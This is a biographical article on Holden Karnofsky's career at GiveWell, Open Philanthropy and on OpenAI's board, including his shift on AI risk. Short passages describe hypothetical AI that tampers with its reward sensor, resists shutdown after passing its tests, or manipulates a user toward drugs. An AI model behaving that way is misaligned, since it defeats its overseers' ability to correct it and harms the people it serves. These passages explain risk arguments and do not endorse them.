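# Holden Karnofsky: A Professional Biography

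## Harvard, Bridgewater and the founding of GiveWell, 2003–2011

Holden Karnofsky is an American philanthropy executive who now works on AI safety. He co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell in 2007, then built and ran Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), one of the largest funders of work on risks from AI. He sat on the board of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, from 2017 to 2021. Since January 2025 he has worked at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and he led the 2026 rewrite of its policy for managing catastrophic risks.

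Karnofsky grew up in the suburbs of Chicago and graduated from Harvard in 2003 with a degree in social studies, an interdisciplinary program in which he mostly took economics, philosophy and psychology. His thesis was titled *Unforced Force*. In a testimonial on Harvard Social Studies' *Philanthropy and Nonprofit* page, he thanks the program for letting him use "whatever mix of methodologies best fit the questions". He says he kept this habit.

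Bridgewater Associates, a hedge fund in Westport, Connecticut, then hired him as a researcher. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *A Quest for the Best* (2007) says he spent three years in the industry, as does Karnofsky's own blog post from the spring of 2007, *The veil of secrecy is lifted. Ladies, the race is on*. He left nearly four years after graduating, so either he started some months after college or he rounded down. The Chronicle also says he left in June 2007, but he had left by the spring. He expected his new salary to start in June, which probably explains the difference.

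Karnofsky told the Chronicle that Bridgewater had taught him the value of "no men", smart colleagues who "will just constantly criticize you and tell you what you're doing wrong." He expected the public to do the same for GiveWell and predicted that many of the attacks would be valid.

### From a charity club to a full-time job

Karnofsky was earning more than he could spend and wanted to give some of it away. He assumed that finding the best charity would be like looking up a phone on a product review site. A web search led him to Charity Navigator, which awards charities up to four stars for their financial health, but the four-star list was too long to choose from. So he wrote to groups that help inner-city youths and asked for data. They usually replied that 99 percent of their money went to programs, and he recalled answering, "I want to know if you help people."

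In 2006 Karnofsky and seven coworkers, including Elie Hassenfeld, formed a club that pooled donations and divided up the research. The charities could seldom supply what the club asked for. According to GiveWell's *Our Story* (2018), private foundations, which had presumably researched the same questions before making grants, refused to share their findings. Karnofsky traces his decision to quit his job to the morning he noticed he had stayed up all night writing about cleft-palate surgery, which he would never have done for the bond market.

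Karnofsky and Hassenfeld spent two weeks of vacation in March 2007 working on a business plan. They raised about $300,000 from former coworkers (the Chronicle's figure is $325,000, including $10,000 from Karnofsky), and Karnofsky's salary fell from $275,000 to $65,000. The money went into the Clear Fund, which the founders billed as the "world's first completely transparent charitable grant maker." GiveWell did the research, the Clear Fund made grants based on it, and a single board governed both.

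### How early GiveWell judged a charity

GiveWell compared charities only within a cause. The founders thought donors should choose for themselves between saving a life in Africa and finding someone a job in New York, because the two benefits are hard to compare. But a death from malaria and a death from diarrhea seemed to them similar enough to compare.

Within a cause, they first looked for evidence that a program worked at all. Some youth charities had shown Karnofsky rising test scores, but he found these unconvincing because the charities had not ruled out other explanations for the increase. At Bridgewater, he had learned to test several explanations for an event before settling on one.

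If the program seemed to work, the founders asked how much it spent per life saved or changed. *Evaluating Charities* (2007), a blog post drawing on a New York Times profile, reports that they asked Smile Train, a charity that repairs cleft palates, how much it spent and how many patients it treated in each region and country. The usual measure, the share of spending that goes to overhead, can't replace this calculation, because a charity may spend 99 percent of its budget on a program that achieves nothing. GiveWell now estimates that its top charities save a life for every $3,500 to $5,500, so $1 million would save roughly 180 to 285 people.

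A charity with a low average cost may still have no immediate use for the next donation, which could sit in a bank account. In the spring of 2007 Karnofsky wrote that GiveWell would look for "proven, effective, scalable" ways of helping people. "Scalable" grew into a separate criterion, "room for more funding", which meant whether a charity could do more of the same work if it had more money.

Finally, GiveWell posted its assessments, favorable and unfavorable, and let charities reply online. It also posted its budget and recordings of its board meetings. In December 2007, shortly before the scandal described below, GiveWell (2007) published a post arguing that transparency and measurement both follow from humility, "probably the last word you ever thought I'd ask to be associated with."

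For the 2007 grant round, according to the Chronicle, the founders scanned the tax records of about 3,500 charities and asked more than 1,000 of them to fill out a survey. Of the 310 that answered, they invited 246 to apply, and more than 130 did. Nineteen of these sought a $25,000 grant for helping disadvantaged adults in New York find work. GiveWell recommended four (the Hope Program, Year Up New York City, Highbridge Community Life Center and St. Nicholas Neighborhood Preservation Corporation) and left the board to pick one. The round totaled $140,000, in four grants of $25,000 and one of $40,000.

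Critics objected to the amount of paperwork GiveWell required for small grants. A MetaFilter member who worked for a nonprofit and posted as Miko estimated that a detailed evaluation could use up 10 to 25 percent of such a grant, or $2,500 to $6,250 of a $25,000 award. Others doubted the founders' competence. Trent Stamp, president of Charity Navigator, told the Chronicle he distrusted "anybody who shows up and says they're smarter than anyone else in the sector."

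GiveWell also made mistakes. The founders had planned to cover five causes in 2007, but by December they expected to finish two. GiveWell's draft report on Vocational Foundation, a New York job-training charity, contained inaccurate information. The errors angered the charity, and Karnofsky called them "inexcusable." GiveWell still planned to recommend the charity after revising the evaluation.

A dispute over two medical-supply charities is harder to judge. Karnofsky had written that AmeriCares and Direct Relief International appeared to do "zero tracking" of their supplies after delivery. Erich Riesenberg, a donor who argued with the staff at length in the comments under GiveWell's *Updated* (2008) board statement, objected that Direct Relief issued detailed monthly reports of its shipments. Shipment reports don't show what happened to the supplies afterwards, so the objection only partly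 answers Karnofsky's claim. But the claim was a public accusation with weak support. When Riesenberg asked for its basis, Karnofsky could say only that other people had made the inquiries and that the charities had generally told them the information was not available.

GiveWell later included several failings from these years in a public list of its mistakes. They include its tone from 2006 to 2011 and the numerical charity ratings it used from July 2009 to November 2010, which confused readers.

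### The MetaFilter episode

On December 20, 2007, the New York Times and the Wall Street Journal ran articles about GiveWell, and CNBC interviewed its founders. The Times article, Stephanie Strom's *2 Young Hedge-Fund Veterans Stir Up the World of Philanthropy* (2007), credited them with "shaking up the field of philanthropy."

Ten days later Karnofsky used an old account to post on Ask MetaFilter, the question-and-answer section of the community site MetaFilter. Under the name "geremiah", his middle name, he complained that charity websites offered only long lists with basic financial data, and asked to hear from someone who had compared charities properly. The New York *Times* (2008) reported that he answered his own question from a new account, "holden0", about half an hour later, after three other people had commented. He recommended GiveWell without mentioning that he ran it. He then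 returned as geremiah, praised GiveWell, marked holden0's answer as the best one and chided a skeptical user for not looking at the link.

The trick lasted about a day. Createquity (2008), an arts and philanthropy blog, credits a site administrator who had been arguing with geremiah and noticed who was behind the account. A song parody in the MetaFilter discussion *Is Givewell still on MeFi's black list?* (2011) instead has Miko catching him. Members of the site then searched for similar posts elsewhere and found them.

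GiveWell eventually published a full list, all of it from December 2007. Besides the MetaFilter posts, Karnofsky had:

- posted a similar question and answer on the site Lifehacker as geremiah
- sent ten emails to bloggers in the name of another staff member, in the tone of an unconnected admirer
- left a comment on the Wall Street Journal's site as "Research24", which he did not remember writing but recognized as his
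- made seven comments elsewhere under his own name without clearly disclosing his position.

Hassenfeld had made seven comments of that last kind and had once posted as "Talia", his girlfriend's name. Karnofsky had also disparaged other organizations, including Charity Navigator, in several of his comments, and some readers thought this was the worst part.

Karnofsky apologized on December 31 in a post titled *I had a lapse in judgment, did a horrible thing* (Karnofsky 2007). He wrote that he had been short of sleep and had wanted his comments to be judged on their merits instead of instantly dismissed as plugs. He also wrote that he had not meant to hide that the GiveWell link came from its founder. Jessamyn, a MetaFilter moderator, replied that this "doesn't ring true to me at all", since he had had ample chances to disclose this. Another moderator, Josh Millard, pointed out that nobody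 logs in under two accounts during a discussion by accident. Karnofsky agreed, admitting that he had asked the question knowing he would answer it. Readers also objected that his phrase "a handle that did not identify me" was a mild way to describe emails sent in a colleague's name. He had also offered MetaFilter money, which made things worse.

The board met by telephone on January 3, 2008. In a published statement, the directors wrote that they had removed Karnofsky as executive director and board secretary, and called his conduct "indefensible" (GiveWell, 2008), though some later accounts describe this as a resignation. They made him a program officer, took $5,000 from his salary to pay for professional development, and offered refunds to everyone who had donated since December 1. He also lost his role as spokesman, and GiveWell explained in a list of questions and answers that a committee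 of the board had taken over running the organization. Hassenfeld did not tell the board about "Talia" until the following week. *Nonprofit Punishes a 2nd Founder for Ruse* (Strom, 2008) reported that the directors fined him $5,000 too but left him in his job.

GiveWell put the recording of the meeting online but, on a lawyer's advice, cut the part in which directors discussed staff performance, according to its *Clear Fund Board Meeting* (2008) page.

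Many people thought the punishment too light. "If I did that at my job, I'd be fired," a MetaFilter user told the Times. The board also had ties to the founders. Several directors had worked with them in the hedge fund industry, and the directors had supplied most of GiveWell's money. Bob Elliott, the chairman, had blogged alongside the founders in GiveWell's first months as "MichiganBob". In a personal note added to the statement, he and the treasurer, Greg Jensen, vouched for Karnofsky's character and rejected the charge that he was running a scam. They were surely right about the scam charge, given the pay cut he had taken to start the project.

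Opinion among philanthropy professionals was more mixed than on MetaFilter. The Hewlett Foundation, which had been considering a grant, told Strom it would "wait and see" but still saw value in the concept. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Should Donors Still Support GiveWell?* (2008) quoted Kelly Kleiman, a nonprofit blogger, who asked why Hewlett was still interested at all. Createquity called the deception disturbing and "such a stupid thing for such smart people to do", but thought it had overshadowed a year of unusually well-documented research.

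### Return and growth

Karnofsky returned to leadership gradually. GiveWell's *Clear Fund Board Meeting* (2008) records that in September 2008 the directors made him board secretary again but declined to restore him as executive director. He later became co-executive director with Hassenfeld, and he held that title when he told readers of LessWrong, a forum about reasoning, that GiveWell regretted the astroturfing (faking grassroots support).

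The organization survived the affair. Hewlett did begin funding it in 2008, and by March 2009 the staff expected their cash to last into 2010. Distrust lingered on MetaFilter. Jessamyn wrote in 2011 that the moderators still examined any link to GiveWell "very very closely", while other users had read its page of mistakes and been impressed.

By then GiveWell had found a more natural audience in effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of helping others that do the most good per dollar or hour. The name came into use only around 2011, but GiveWell had been comparing charities on that basis for four years, and the philosopher Peter Singer, whose arguments inspired much of the movement, was recommending GiveWell to donors.

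Donations to the charities GiveWell recommends, which it calls "money moved", came to $1.6 million in 2010. The figure was about $9.6 million in 2012, according to a GiveWell board agenda, and $110 million in 2015. Part of the rise came from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, which became a major giver to the same charities during this period. GiveWell disbursed about $397 million in its 2024 fiscal year.

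## From GiveWell Labs to Open Philanthropy, 2011–2021

While donations through GiveWell were growing, Karnofsky was running out of charities to recommend. By 2012 he had concluded that only a few kinds of program met GiveWell's standards of evidence and cost, nearly all of them in global health and nutrition. A trial can show within a few years whether bed nets prevent deaths from malaria, but no similar trial can test a campaign to change a law or preparations for a pandemic that may never come. GiveWell's method therefore couldn't rank such work against bed nets.

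Karnofsky described another obstacle in *Some History Behind Our Shifting Approach to Research* (2012). He had expected charities to bring their own plans to donors, as companies do to investors. Instead, when it asked charities what they would do with more unrestricted money, many asked what GiveWell wanted to fund. Large funders apparently set the agenda, so a donor who only chose among existing charities was choosing among other donors' plans.

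### GiveWell Labs

In September 2011, Karnofsky's *Announcing GiveWell Labs* (2011) introduced a partial solution, a new research arm that could consider any project in any field. It would take up about a quarter of GiveWell's research time, and donors had already committed at least $1 million to whatever it chose. The pledge allowed GiveWell to recommend projects that needed a fixed sum, which it had been unable to do when it didn't know whether its readers would send $1,000 or $1 million.

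In *Why GiveWell Labs?* (2011), Karnofsky wrote that he also wanted to advise people who gave $1 million or more a year. He argued that a donor's choice of field could matter more than any later decision, and that the best field could change quickly. For example, medical research for poor countries might have been an excellent choice until the Gates Foundation entered the field and funded the best opportunities. In 2012 GiveWell wrote that most foundations picked their causes "from the heart" and asked critical questions only afterwards.

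Some supporters disliked the new direction, and Karnofsky answered them in *Objections and Concerns About Our New Direction* (2012). They worried that GiveWell would favor projects it had helped to design over charities that asked for money. He promised to list the two separately. Others thought it should stick to global health, which it was still learning about. He replied that GiveWell had never been a group of global health experts and that people valued it for its approach. He conceded that it would have to rely more on intuition, but he thought it could hardly urge all philanthropists to be systematic if it was systematic only where measurement was easiest.

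### Good Ventures and the separation from GiveWell

Tuna, a former Wall Street Journal reporter, and Moskovitz started Good Ventures in 2011 and planned to give away most of their fortune within their lifetimes. Tuna joined GiveWell's board that April. In December, *Guest post from Cari Tuna* announced $500,000 for the Against Malaria Foundation and $250,000 for the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative, GiveWell's two top charities.

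In June 2012, Karnofsky announced in *GiveWell and Good Ventures* that the two organizations would "act as a single team" wherever their interests overlapped. They kept a common list of priorities and divided up the research, but each controlled its own money. If someone brought Tuna an idea in a field GiveWell was handling, she passed it on.

That summer a briefing paper for GiveWell's board warned that losing a single major funder could sharply reduce donations, and that a close partnership could weaken GiveWell's control of its research agenda. The board concluded that GiveWell did not plan to merge with Good Ventures or become its consultant. GiveWell kept to this, but Labs grew into a staff that chose grants mainly for one couple to fund, which was close to what the board had ruled out.

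GiveWell and Good Ventures renamed GiveWell Labs the Open Philanthropy Project in August 2014. "Open" meant both willing to consider many causes and open about its reasoning. Karnofsky (2014) wrote in *Open Philanthropy Project (formerly GiveWell Labs)* that they wanted a name that belonged to neither partner and a brand distinct from GiveWell's. The project was not yet an organization, and everyone who worked on it was still formally at GiveWell or Good Ventures.

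The legal separation took effect on June 1, 2017. By then most staff worked on only one of the two projects. Karnofsky explained in *The Open Philanthropy Project Is Now an Independent Organization* (2017) that if the two teams had met for the first time that year, they would not have chosen to merge. He also wanted to protect GiveWell's reputation from Open Philanthropy's more debatable grants.

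GiveWell sold the project's assets to the new organization for $2.65 million, and 15 employees, including Karnofsky, moved there. Karnofsky, Tuna and Hassenfeld sat on GiveWell's board and were about to help govern the new organization, so GiveWell excluded all three from the decision and hired a valuation firm.

Open Philanthropy became a limited liability company. This let it recommend investments in businesses and, potentially, political donations, but donors could no longer deduct what they paid toward its running costs.

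| Date | Legal status | Who held which post |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2011, GiveWell Labs | Part of GiveWell | Karnofsky and Hassenfeld: co-executive directors of GiveWell. Tuna: president of Good Ventures and GiveWell director |
| August 2014, Open Philanthropy Project | A brand shared by GiveWell and Good Ventures | Karnofsky and Hassenfeld still ran GiveWell |
| June 2017, Open Philanthropy Project | Independent company | Karnofsky: executive director. Board: Karnofsky, Tuna, Moskovitz, Hassenfeld and Alexander Berger. Hassenfeld: sole executive director of GiveWell |
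| June 2021, Open Philanthropy | Independent | Karnofsky and Berger: co-CEOs. Tuna: president |

Sources give different founding dates for Open Philanthropy because they count from different steps in its formation. The reference entry *Open Philanthropy* on a forum for effective altruists starts in late 2011, while the organization's own press release counts its giving from 2014. Some sources list Karnofsky, Tuna and Moskovitz as the founders. In *Alexander Berger is Now Sole CEO of Open Philanthropy*, Karnofsky (2023) also counts Berger, who started working with him in 2011, as a co-founder.

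### Importance, neglectedness and tractability

Open Philanthropy chose causes by three criteria. Importance meant how many individuals a problem affected, how deeply, and how much good a major victory would do. Neglectedness meant how little attention the problem received from others, especially large philanthropists. Tractability meant how likely a funder was to make real progress.

A cause didn't have to do well on all three criteria. Karnofsky chose criminal justice reform largely because it looked tractable, although many organizations already worked on it. Work on global catastrophic risks offered few signs of progress along the way but scored highly on importance. The staff had to judge how far strength on one criterion made up for weakness on another. Coefficient Giving's *Strategic Cause Selection* reports that over the past decade the organization has come to give importance significantly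 more weight than the other two.

### Hits-based giving

At an Open Philanthropy (2017) research event, Karnofsky called "hits-based giving" a consistent theme of the organization's work. He borrowed the idea from venture capital, where a few huge successes pay for many failures. He was willing to back a project with a 90 percent chance of failing if success would do enough good.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a funder has $10 million for ten equal grants. Ten safe grants would prevent 200 deaths each, close to GiveWell's current rate per $1 million, for a total of 2,000. Ten long shots would each have a one-in-ten chance of preventing 5,000 deaths, otherwise preventing none. If exactly one long shot succeeds, the funder prevents 5,000 deaths, two and a half times as many as with the safe grants. The expected value of the ten long shots, meaning their average total over many repetitions,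 is also 5,000 deaths prevented.

There is still a 35 percent chance that all the long shots fail. The comparison also depends on estimating the odds correctly. If each grant's real chance of success is one in 25, the two portfolios prevent equally many deaths, and if it is one in 50, the safe one prevents twice as many.

Karnofsky's main evidence came from history. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for the agricultural research that led to the Green Revolution, which by some accounts saved over a billion people from starvation. Katharine McCormick, a philanthropist and feminist, funded the crucial early research on the contraceptive pill. Karnofsky picked these cases because they had succeeded, so they show that philanthropy can produce enormous hits but not how often it does.

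The approach reversed several of GiveWell's habits. Karnofsky no longer required strong evidence or agreement among experts, and he didn't expect to justify every grant fully in writing. He feared that requiring full justification would lead staff to avoid good grants that were hard to explain. He and Tuna both had to approve each grant, but he hoped eventually to leave most decisions to the specialist who knew the field best. He thought a committee would tend to choose defensible grants over extraordinary ones.

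### Worldview diversification

Karnofsky still had to decide how to divide money among causes that rested on different values. He addressed this in *Worldview Diversification* (2016), where he defined a "worldview" as a set of highly debatable beliefs that favor one kind of giving. The beliefs may concern facts, morality or how to handle uncertainty.

He began with the case against dividing the money. GiveWell estimated that the Against Malaria Foundation could save a year of human life for about $100. Open Philanthropy estimated that campaigns aimed at food companies spared over 200 hens from cages per dollar. If each hen's life improved by 25% for two years, a dollar did as much good as adding 100 years of hen life. Someone who valued a year of a hen's life as much as a year of a human's would conclude that the campaigns did 10,000 times as much good per dollar. Someone who valued it at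 a hundredth as much would still find them 100 times better, and someone who thought hens did not matter morally would consider the money wasted. It would be a strange coincidence if the two causes were about equally good, so a funder might as well give all the money to the one it thought was better.

His answer relied on diminishing returns. He guessed that in fields such as farm animal welfare, ten times as much money would do only about twice as much good. He imagined ten worldviews, one of them five times as good as each of the others. If a tenth of the budget does one unit of good in an ordinary worldview, putting the whole budget into the best one does 10 units (two times five), while splitting it equally among all ten does 14 (five plus nine).

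On these numbers, spreading the money is better only if the best worldview is less than nine times as good as the rest. The hen example gave ratios of 100 and 10,000, so diminishing returns alone would not justify spreading the money in that case. Karnofsky accepted that a gap of several orders of magnitude would probably outweigh diminishing returns, but he distrusted such calculations and tended to see the plausible worldviews as roughly comparable.

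He had another argument that avoids comparing them. If people with different values made a deal before they knew which of them would be rich, they might agree that whoever got the money would fund everyone's causes up to the point of diminishing returns. On his figures, the rich person's favorite cause would lose half its benefit, while the others would gain much more than they would without the deal. This argument is more persuasive for the hens, but it requires first deciding whose values to include in the deal.

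Spreading the money also let Open Philanthropy build expertise in causes it might later favor. Karnofsky never proposed giving each cause an equal share, and he didn't recommend the method to someone giving $100,000 a year or less.

### Scale and objections

By August 2019 Open Philanthropy had made about 650 grants worth $857 million, an average of $1.3 million each. Outside AI, its main fields were global health, scientific research, pandemic preparedness, farm animal welfare and criminal justice reform, with smaller programs in immigration and economic policy. One grantee was the biochemist David Baker, who shared a Nobel Prize in 2024 for designing proteins. His institute received $11.3 million from Open Philanthropy in 2018, long after he had begun the prize-winning work.

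Giving on this scale gave a few people a lot of power. Some critics complained that Open Philanthropy's money was drawing experienced biosecurity researchers toward extremely unlikely catastrophes. Karnofsky himself had written in 2012 that funders who set a poor agenda suffer no consequences except those they impose on themselves. His remedy was to publish his reasoning so that outsiders could criticize it, though they would have no power to stop a grant. The 2012 board paper promised "full details", but in 2017 Karnofsky promised write-ups of only "many" grants.

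Karnofsky also shared a house with people from the effective altruism movement and took advice from friends in it, so a grant could depend more on his social circle than on its merits. He argued that he would lose some of his best advice if he excluded friends. Staff were to disclose their connections to decision-makers, look for counterarguments and consult colleagues who had no such ties. He accepted that some risk would remain.

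Open Philanthropy found it harder to reduce its dependence on one couple's fortune. Good Ventures paid for most of its grants and running costs, while GiveWell caps the support it takes from the same source at 20 percent of its operating expenses, according to GiveWell (2017). Karnofsky hoped that working across several worldviews would attract donors with different values, but they arrived in large numbers only around the time he left. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that outside donors gave more than $300 million on Open Philanthropy's advice in the two years before November 2025. That month it became Coefficient Giving, a name meant to reflect its work with many donors. It had given more than $4 billion since 2014, according to Coefficient Giving (2025).

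Even sympathetic readers worried about the weak feedback. In December 2016, Peter Wildeford's *How many hits does hits-based giving get?* offered $1,500 for a study of how often such grants succeed. Karnofsky agreed that a funder with a single long-shot cause might never learn whether it was choosing well. He argued that with ten very different causes, getting no hits would at least suggest a mistake. That would be weak evidence, though, because in the illustration above, a funder whose one-in-ten estimate was correct would still see no hits about a third of the time. Karnofsky himself called the benefit limited, since he was making few bets and reasoning about them in similar ways.

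### Two chief executives

In June 2021 Open Philanthropy promoted Berger to co-CEO, and he and Karnofsky both reported directly to the board. Karnofsky wrote in *Open Philanthropy's New Co-CEO* that the promotion recognized an existing division of labor, in which he concentrated on the very long-run future and Berger led most of the work on helping people and animals within our lifetimes.

Karnofsky kept pandemic preparedness, AI risk and efforts to get more people working on the long-run future. Berger took global health and development, scientific research, farm animal welfare and criminal justice reform. The criminal justice program became a separate organization that year. They called Berger's half "Global Health and Wellbeing" because its old label, "near-termism", wrongly implied that his half placed no value on future generations.

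Berger's team judged grants by how much they would improve health or wellbeing, while Karnofsky's judged them by how much they would raise the chance of a very long-lasting, good future. Berger's team also gave more weight to evidence and track records. Karnofsky expected Berger's grants to show recognizable results within about ten years, but thought it might take decades to learn whether some key premises of his own work were true.

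## Changing his mind on AI and joining OpenAI's board, 2012–2021

In 2012 Karnofsky advised donors against supporting the best-known organization working on AI risk, the Singularity Institute, which became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. By 2021 he was responsible for all of Open Philanthropy's work on AI risk.

The institute's researchers, of whom Eliezer Yudkowsky was the best known, expected a computer far more intelligent than people to reshape the world to suit whatever goal its programmers had given it, and to wipe out humanity unless that goal closely matched human values. They wanted to work out in advance how to give such a machine a "Friendly" goal. Karnofsky first heard these ideas in 2007. In a GiveWell (2010) blog post he accepted that AI carried enormous risks and benefits, but he didn't think the institute was a strong giving opportunity.

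### The 2012 critique

He gave his full reasons in May 2012 in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, which he posted on LessWrong because GiveWell's readers kept asking about the group.

His first objection was that the institute's plan would probably end in disaster even if everything seemed to go well. Karnofsky imagined that its researchers had built a superintelligent machine and written a formal argument that its goal was Friendly, and that 100 brilliant and experienced people had checked the argument. He still put the chance of catastrophe above 90 percent if they switched the machine on. The argument might contain an error, the programmers might have formalized the wrong values, or the machine's model of the world might have a flaw that appeared only later. He thought complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them along the way.

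He also thought the institute had overlooked a safer design, which he called a "tool". Google Maps, for example, scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver decides whether to take it. An "agent" makes the same kind of calculation but then carries out the best-scoring action itself. Programmers can normally separate the calculation from the action, so he expected advanced AI to work as a tool by default. A powerful enough tool might even help researchers design a safe agent.

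Some people had told him that developers would build agents anyway, to gain power before their rivals did. He replied that developers that reckless would also ignore a theory of Friendliness, so the remedy was security measures to stop them. He didn't consider that ordinary companies might build agents because customers wanted them, as the leading AI developers now do.

His third objection was that the institute's scenario depended on a sudden jump from specialized programs to a general intelligence. If specialized AI transformed the world first, a theory written in 2012 would be useless, like "trying to design Facebook before the Internet was in use". He saw a more than 90 percent chance that the distinction between Friendly and unfriendly goals would prove meaningless or unimportant.

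Karnofsky also criticized the institute itself, which he thought had few impressive endorsements or achievements. He saw no good evidence for its staff's apparent belief that they were unusually rational. It had lost $118,803 to theft in 2009, more than a fifth of that year's budget. Supporters often told him that even a tiny chance of success would justify a donation, given the stakes. He rejected this argument and pointed out that the institute's leaders did too. But he considered preventing human extinction a fairly promising cause and planned to investigate it.

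### The institute's reply

Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, read a draft and agreed that the complaints either were correct or had never received a clear answer. Karnofsky offered to read up to 50,000 words of official response, and the institute sent him 13,940.

Muehlhauser argued in *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute* (2012) that AI risk deserved priority over other threats to humanity, because a safe superintelligence could protect people from threats such as engineered diseases, while preventing those diseases would only buy time until the next dangerous technology. In the comments, he added that governments restrict the rare materials needed for nuclear weapons but could hardly ban AI research, which needs only computers. Karnofsky replied that the broader the institute's mission, the more impressive its team would have to be.

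In response to the tool proposal, Yudkowsky argued that a machine that only gives advice still has to choose what to tell its user, and that programmers have to specify what counts as a good answer. If they score answers by how happy the user ends up, the machine might persuade the user to take drugs. Users also can't check some kinds of advice. The chess computer Deep Blue, for example, chose its moves by comparing far more sequences than a person could review. Yudkowsky concluded that designing a safe tool would require much the same expertise as designing a safe agent.

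Yudkowsky also disputed that tools were the natural default, pointing out that a car adjusts its fuel mix without asking the driver. He showed that an advisory machine could be dangerous, but not that it would be as dangerous as an agent, and Karnofsky had claimed only that tools were safer.

### What changed his mind

Karnofsky announced his change of view in September 2016 in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* and gave a longer account in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. His main question was why so few AI experts shared MIRI's worries. In 2012 he had assumed they had strong counterarguments, probably something like the tool-agent distinction, and weren't bothering to state them.

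After Karnofsky moved to San Francisco in 2013, he met more people who worked in AI. Their colleagues mostly seemed uninterested in AI's risks, or afraid of looking unserious, and had no particular reason for dismissing them. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*. Karnofsky had skimmed it before it came out, found its message much like MIRI's, and would have predicted that AI researchers would ignore or pan it.

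Instead the book drew much favorable attention, and Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, agreed that matching a machine's goals to human values was a real problem. Karnofsky thought the published criticisms were weak, and he saw no researcher using his tool-agent argument. Reports from a conference that the nonprofit Future of Life Institute held in Puerto Rico in early 2015 convinced him that the counterarguments he had imagined didn't exist and that no academic field had the relevant expertise.

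Most of this evidence is about experts. It removed a reason for ignoring the risk but does little to show how large the risk is. Karnofsky's technical reasons bear more directly on the size of the risk. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to earn as much reward as possible, which seemed to make agents easier to build than tools. Deep learning, which trains large neural networks on data, produced programs whose workings were hard to inspect.

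He had also read about philanthropists, scientists and thinkers such as Jeremy Bentham who had been right about important things mainly by reasoning. Their example made him less insistent on feedback loops, in which people try something, see how it goes and adjust. He lived with Nick Beckstead, a colleague who had come from Bostrom's institute at Oxford, but he considered his social circle a minor influence.

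| Karnofsky's view in 2012 | His view in 2016 |
| --- | --- |
| The lack of expert support suggests that strong counterarguments exist | He dropped this |
| Advanced AI will probably take the form of tools | He still saw some potential in tools but thought the approach more likely to prove infeasible |
| The institute is weak as an organization | He thought it had improved significantly |
| Projects without feedback loops are unlikely to do much good | He softened this, but still thought effective altruists gave feedback too little weight |
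| A tiny chance of success does not justify a donation | He kept this, but found that key MIRI staff did not rely on such arguments |

Neither account revisits his two 90 percent estimates. He could have kept the first without contradiction, because if even a carefully checked design would probably fail, that is a reason both to doubt MIRI's plan and to worry about AI.

### Transformative AI and the first grants

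Open Philanthropy had already made AI risk a major priority for 2016. That May, in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Karnofsky defined "transformative AI" as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. He added a more detailed definition, which any of the following would meet:

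- AI that could do all the work of human scientists in developing a technology that drives such a transition
- AI that could do the jobs that made up most of the world's full-time employment, or more than half of its wages, in 2016, at a cost similar to that of human workers
- surveillance, autonomous weapons or another AI technology that itself becomes the main driver of such a transition.

The machine wouldn't need consciousness or the full range of human abilities.

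Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10 percent or more. He was highly confident only that a thorough investigation would put it at 1 percent or more. In a survey of leading AI researchers, the median respondent gave a 10 percent chance that AI could do most human professions by 2024, but Karnofsky distrusted such off-the-cuff answers. He relied more on long discussions with three technical advisers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. He acknowledged that they were close friends, early in their careers and not a representative sample. Open Philanthropy later called the forecast "very contentious".

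In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky applied Open Philanthropy's three criteria to the cause. He considered it important because dictators or terrorists might misuse transformative AI, or a capable system might pursue the wrong goal. For example, a program that learns from rewards might tamper with the sensor that reports them and resist any attempt to shut it down. It might do this only after it had passed its tests and become quite sophisticated. Karnofsky didn't think a global catastrophe was very likely, but he thought the stakes made even a small chance important.

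Few philanthropists were funding such work, and he had come to believe that researchers could already make progress on some of the technical problems. He opposed early regulation, which he thought could slow useful systems or drive research underground.

His team also tried to find people who disagreed. They asked 35 AI researchers for a conversation, spoke to 25, and found fewer strong skeptics than they had expected. But several prominent researchers whom they suspected of skepticism declined to talk, which made the result less reassuring.

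Open Philanthropy helped fund the Future of Life Institute's research grants in 2015. *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence* credits the institute with helping to win Karnofsky over. In 2016 Open Philanthropy paid for a new center under Russell at the University of California, Berkeley. It also gave MIRI $500,000, though it had serious doubts about the group's technical research.

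### The OpenAI grant

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy announced a much larger grant, $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a small nonprofit research lab founded in 2015. OpenAI had asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed a partnership in response. Karnofsky would join the board and, with one other director, oversee OpenAI's safety and governance work. Open Philanthropy (2017) expected most of the benefit to come from this role rather than the money.

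The grant was typical of hits-based giving. If transformative AI came within 20 years, a lab building it would probably have far more influence than a group that only studied the risks. Open Philanthropy thought OpenAI and DeepMind, Google's AI lab, best fit that description. Working closely with one of them would help it meet leading researchers and make safety a more respectable career. Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week. He expected to argue for research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what their designers intend), analysis of future policy problems and high-quality basic research.

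Open Philanthropy disclosed several personal ties to OpenAI. Amodei and another OpenAI researcher, Paul Christiano, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The announcement described no safeguard against these conflicts, such as leaving the decision to someone without such ties. Open Philanthropy had also relied largely on its technical advisers, at least two of whom worked at OpenAI, when it judged OpenAI to be one of the two leading labs.

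They were right about OpenAI's importance, but a funder without these ties might have asked for more, such as a permanent board seat.

### Leaving the board

Daniela Amodei, by then Karnofsky's wife, also went to work at OpenAI. In 2021 she, her brother and several former colleagues founded Anthropic, a direct competitor. She became its president and her brother became chief executive (Fortune, 2025). Karnofsky left OpenAI's board that fall, citing the potential conflict of interest, according to Loeber's *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*.

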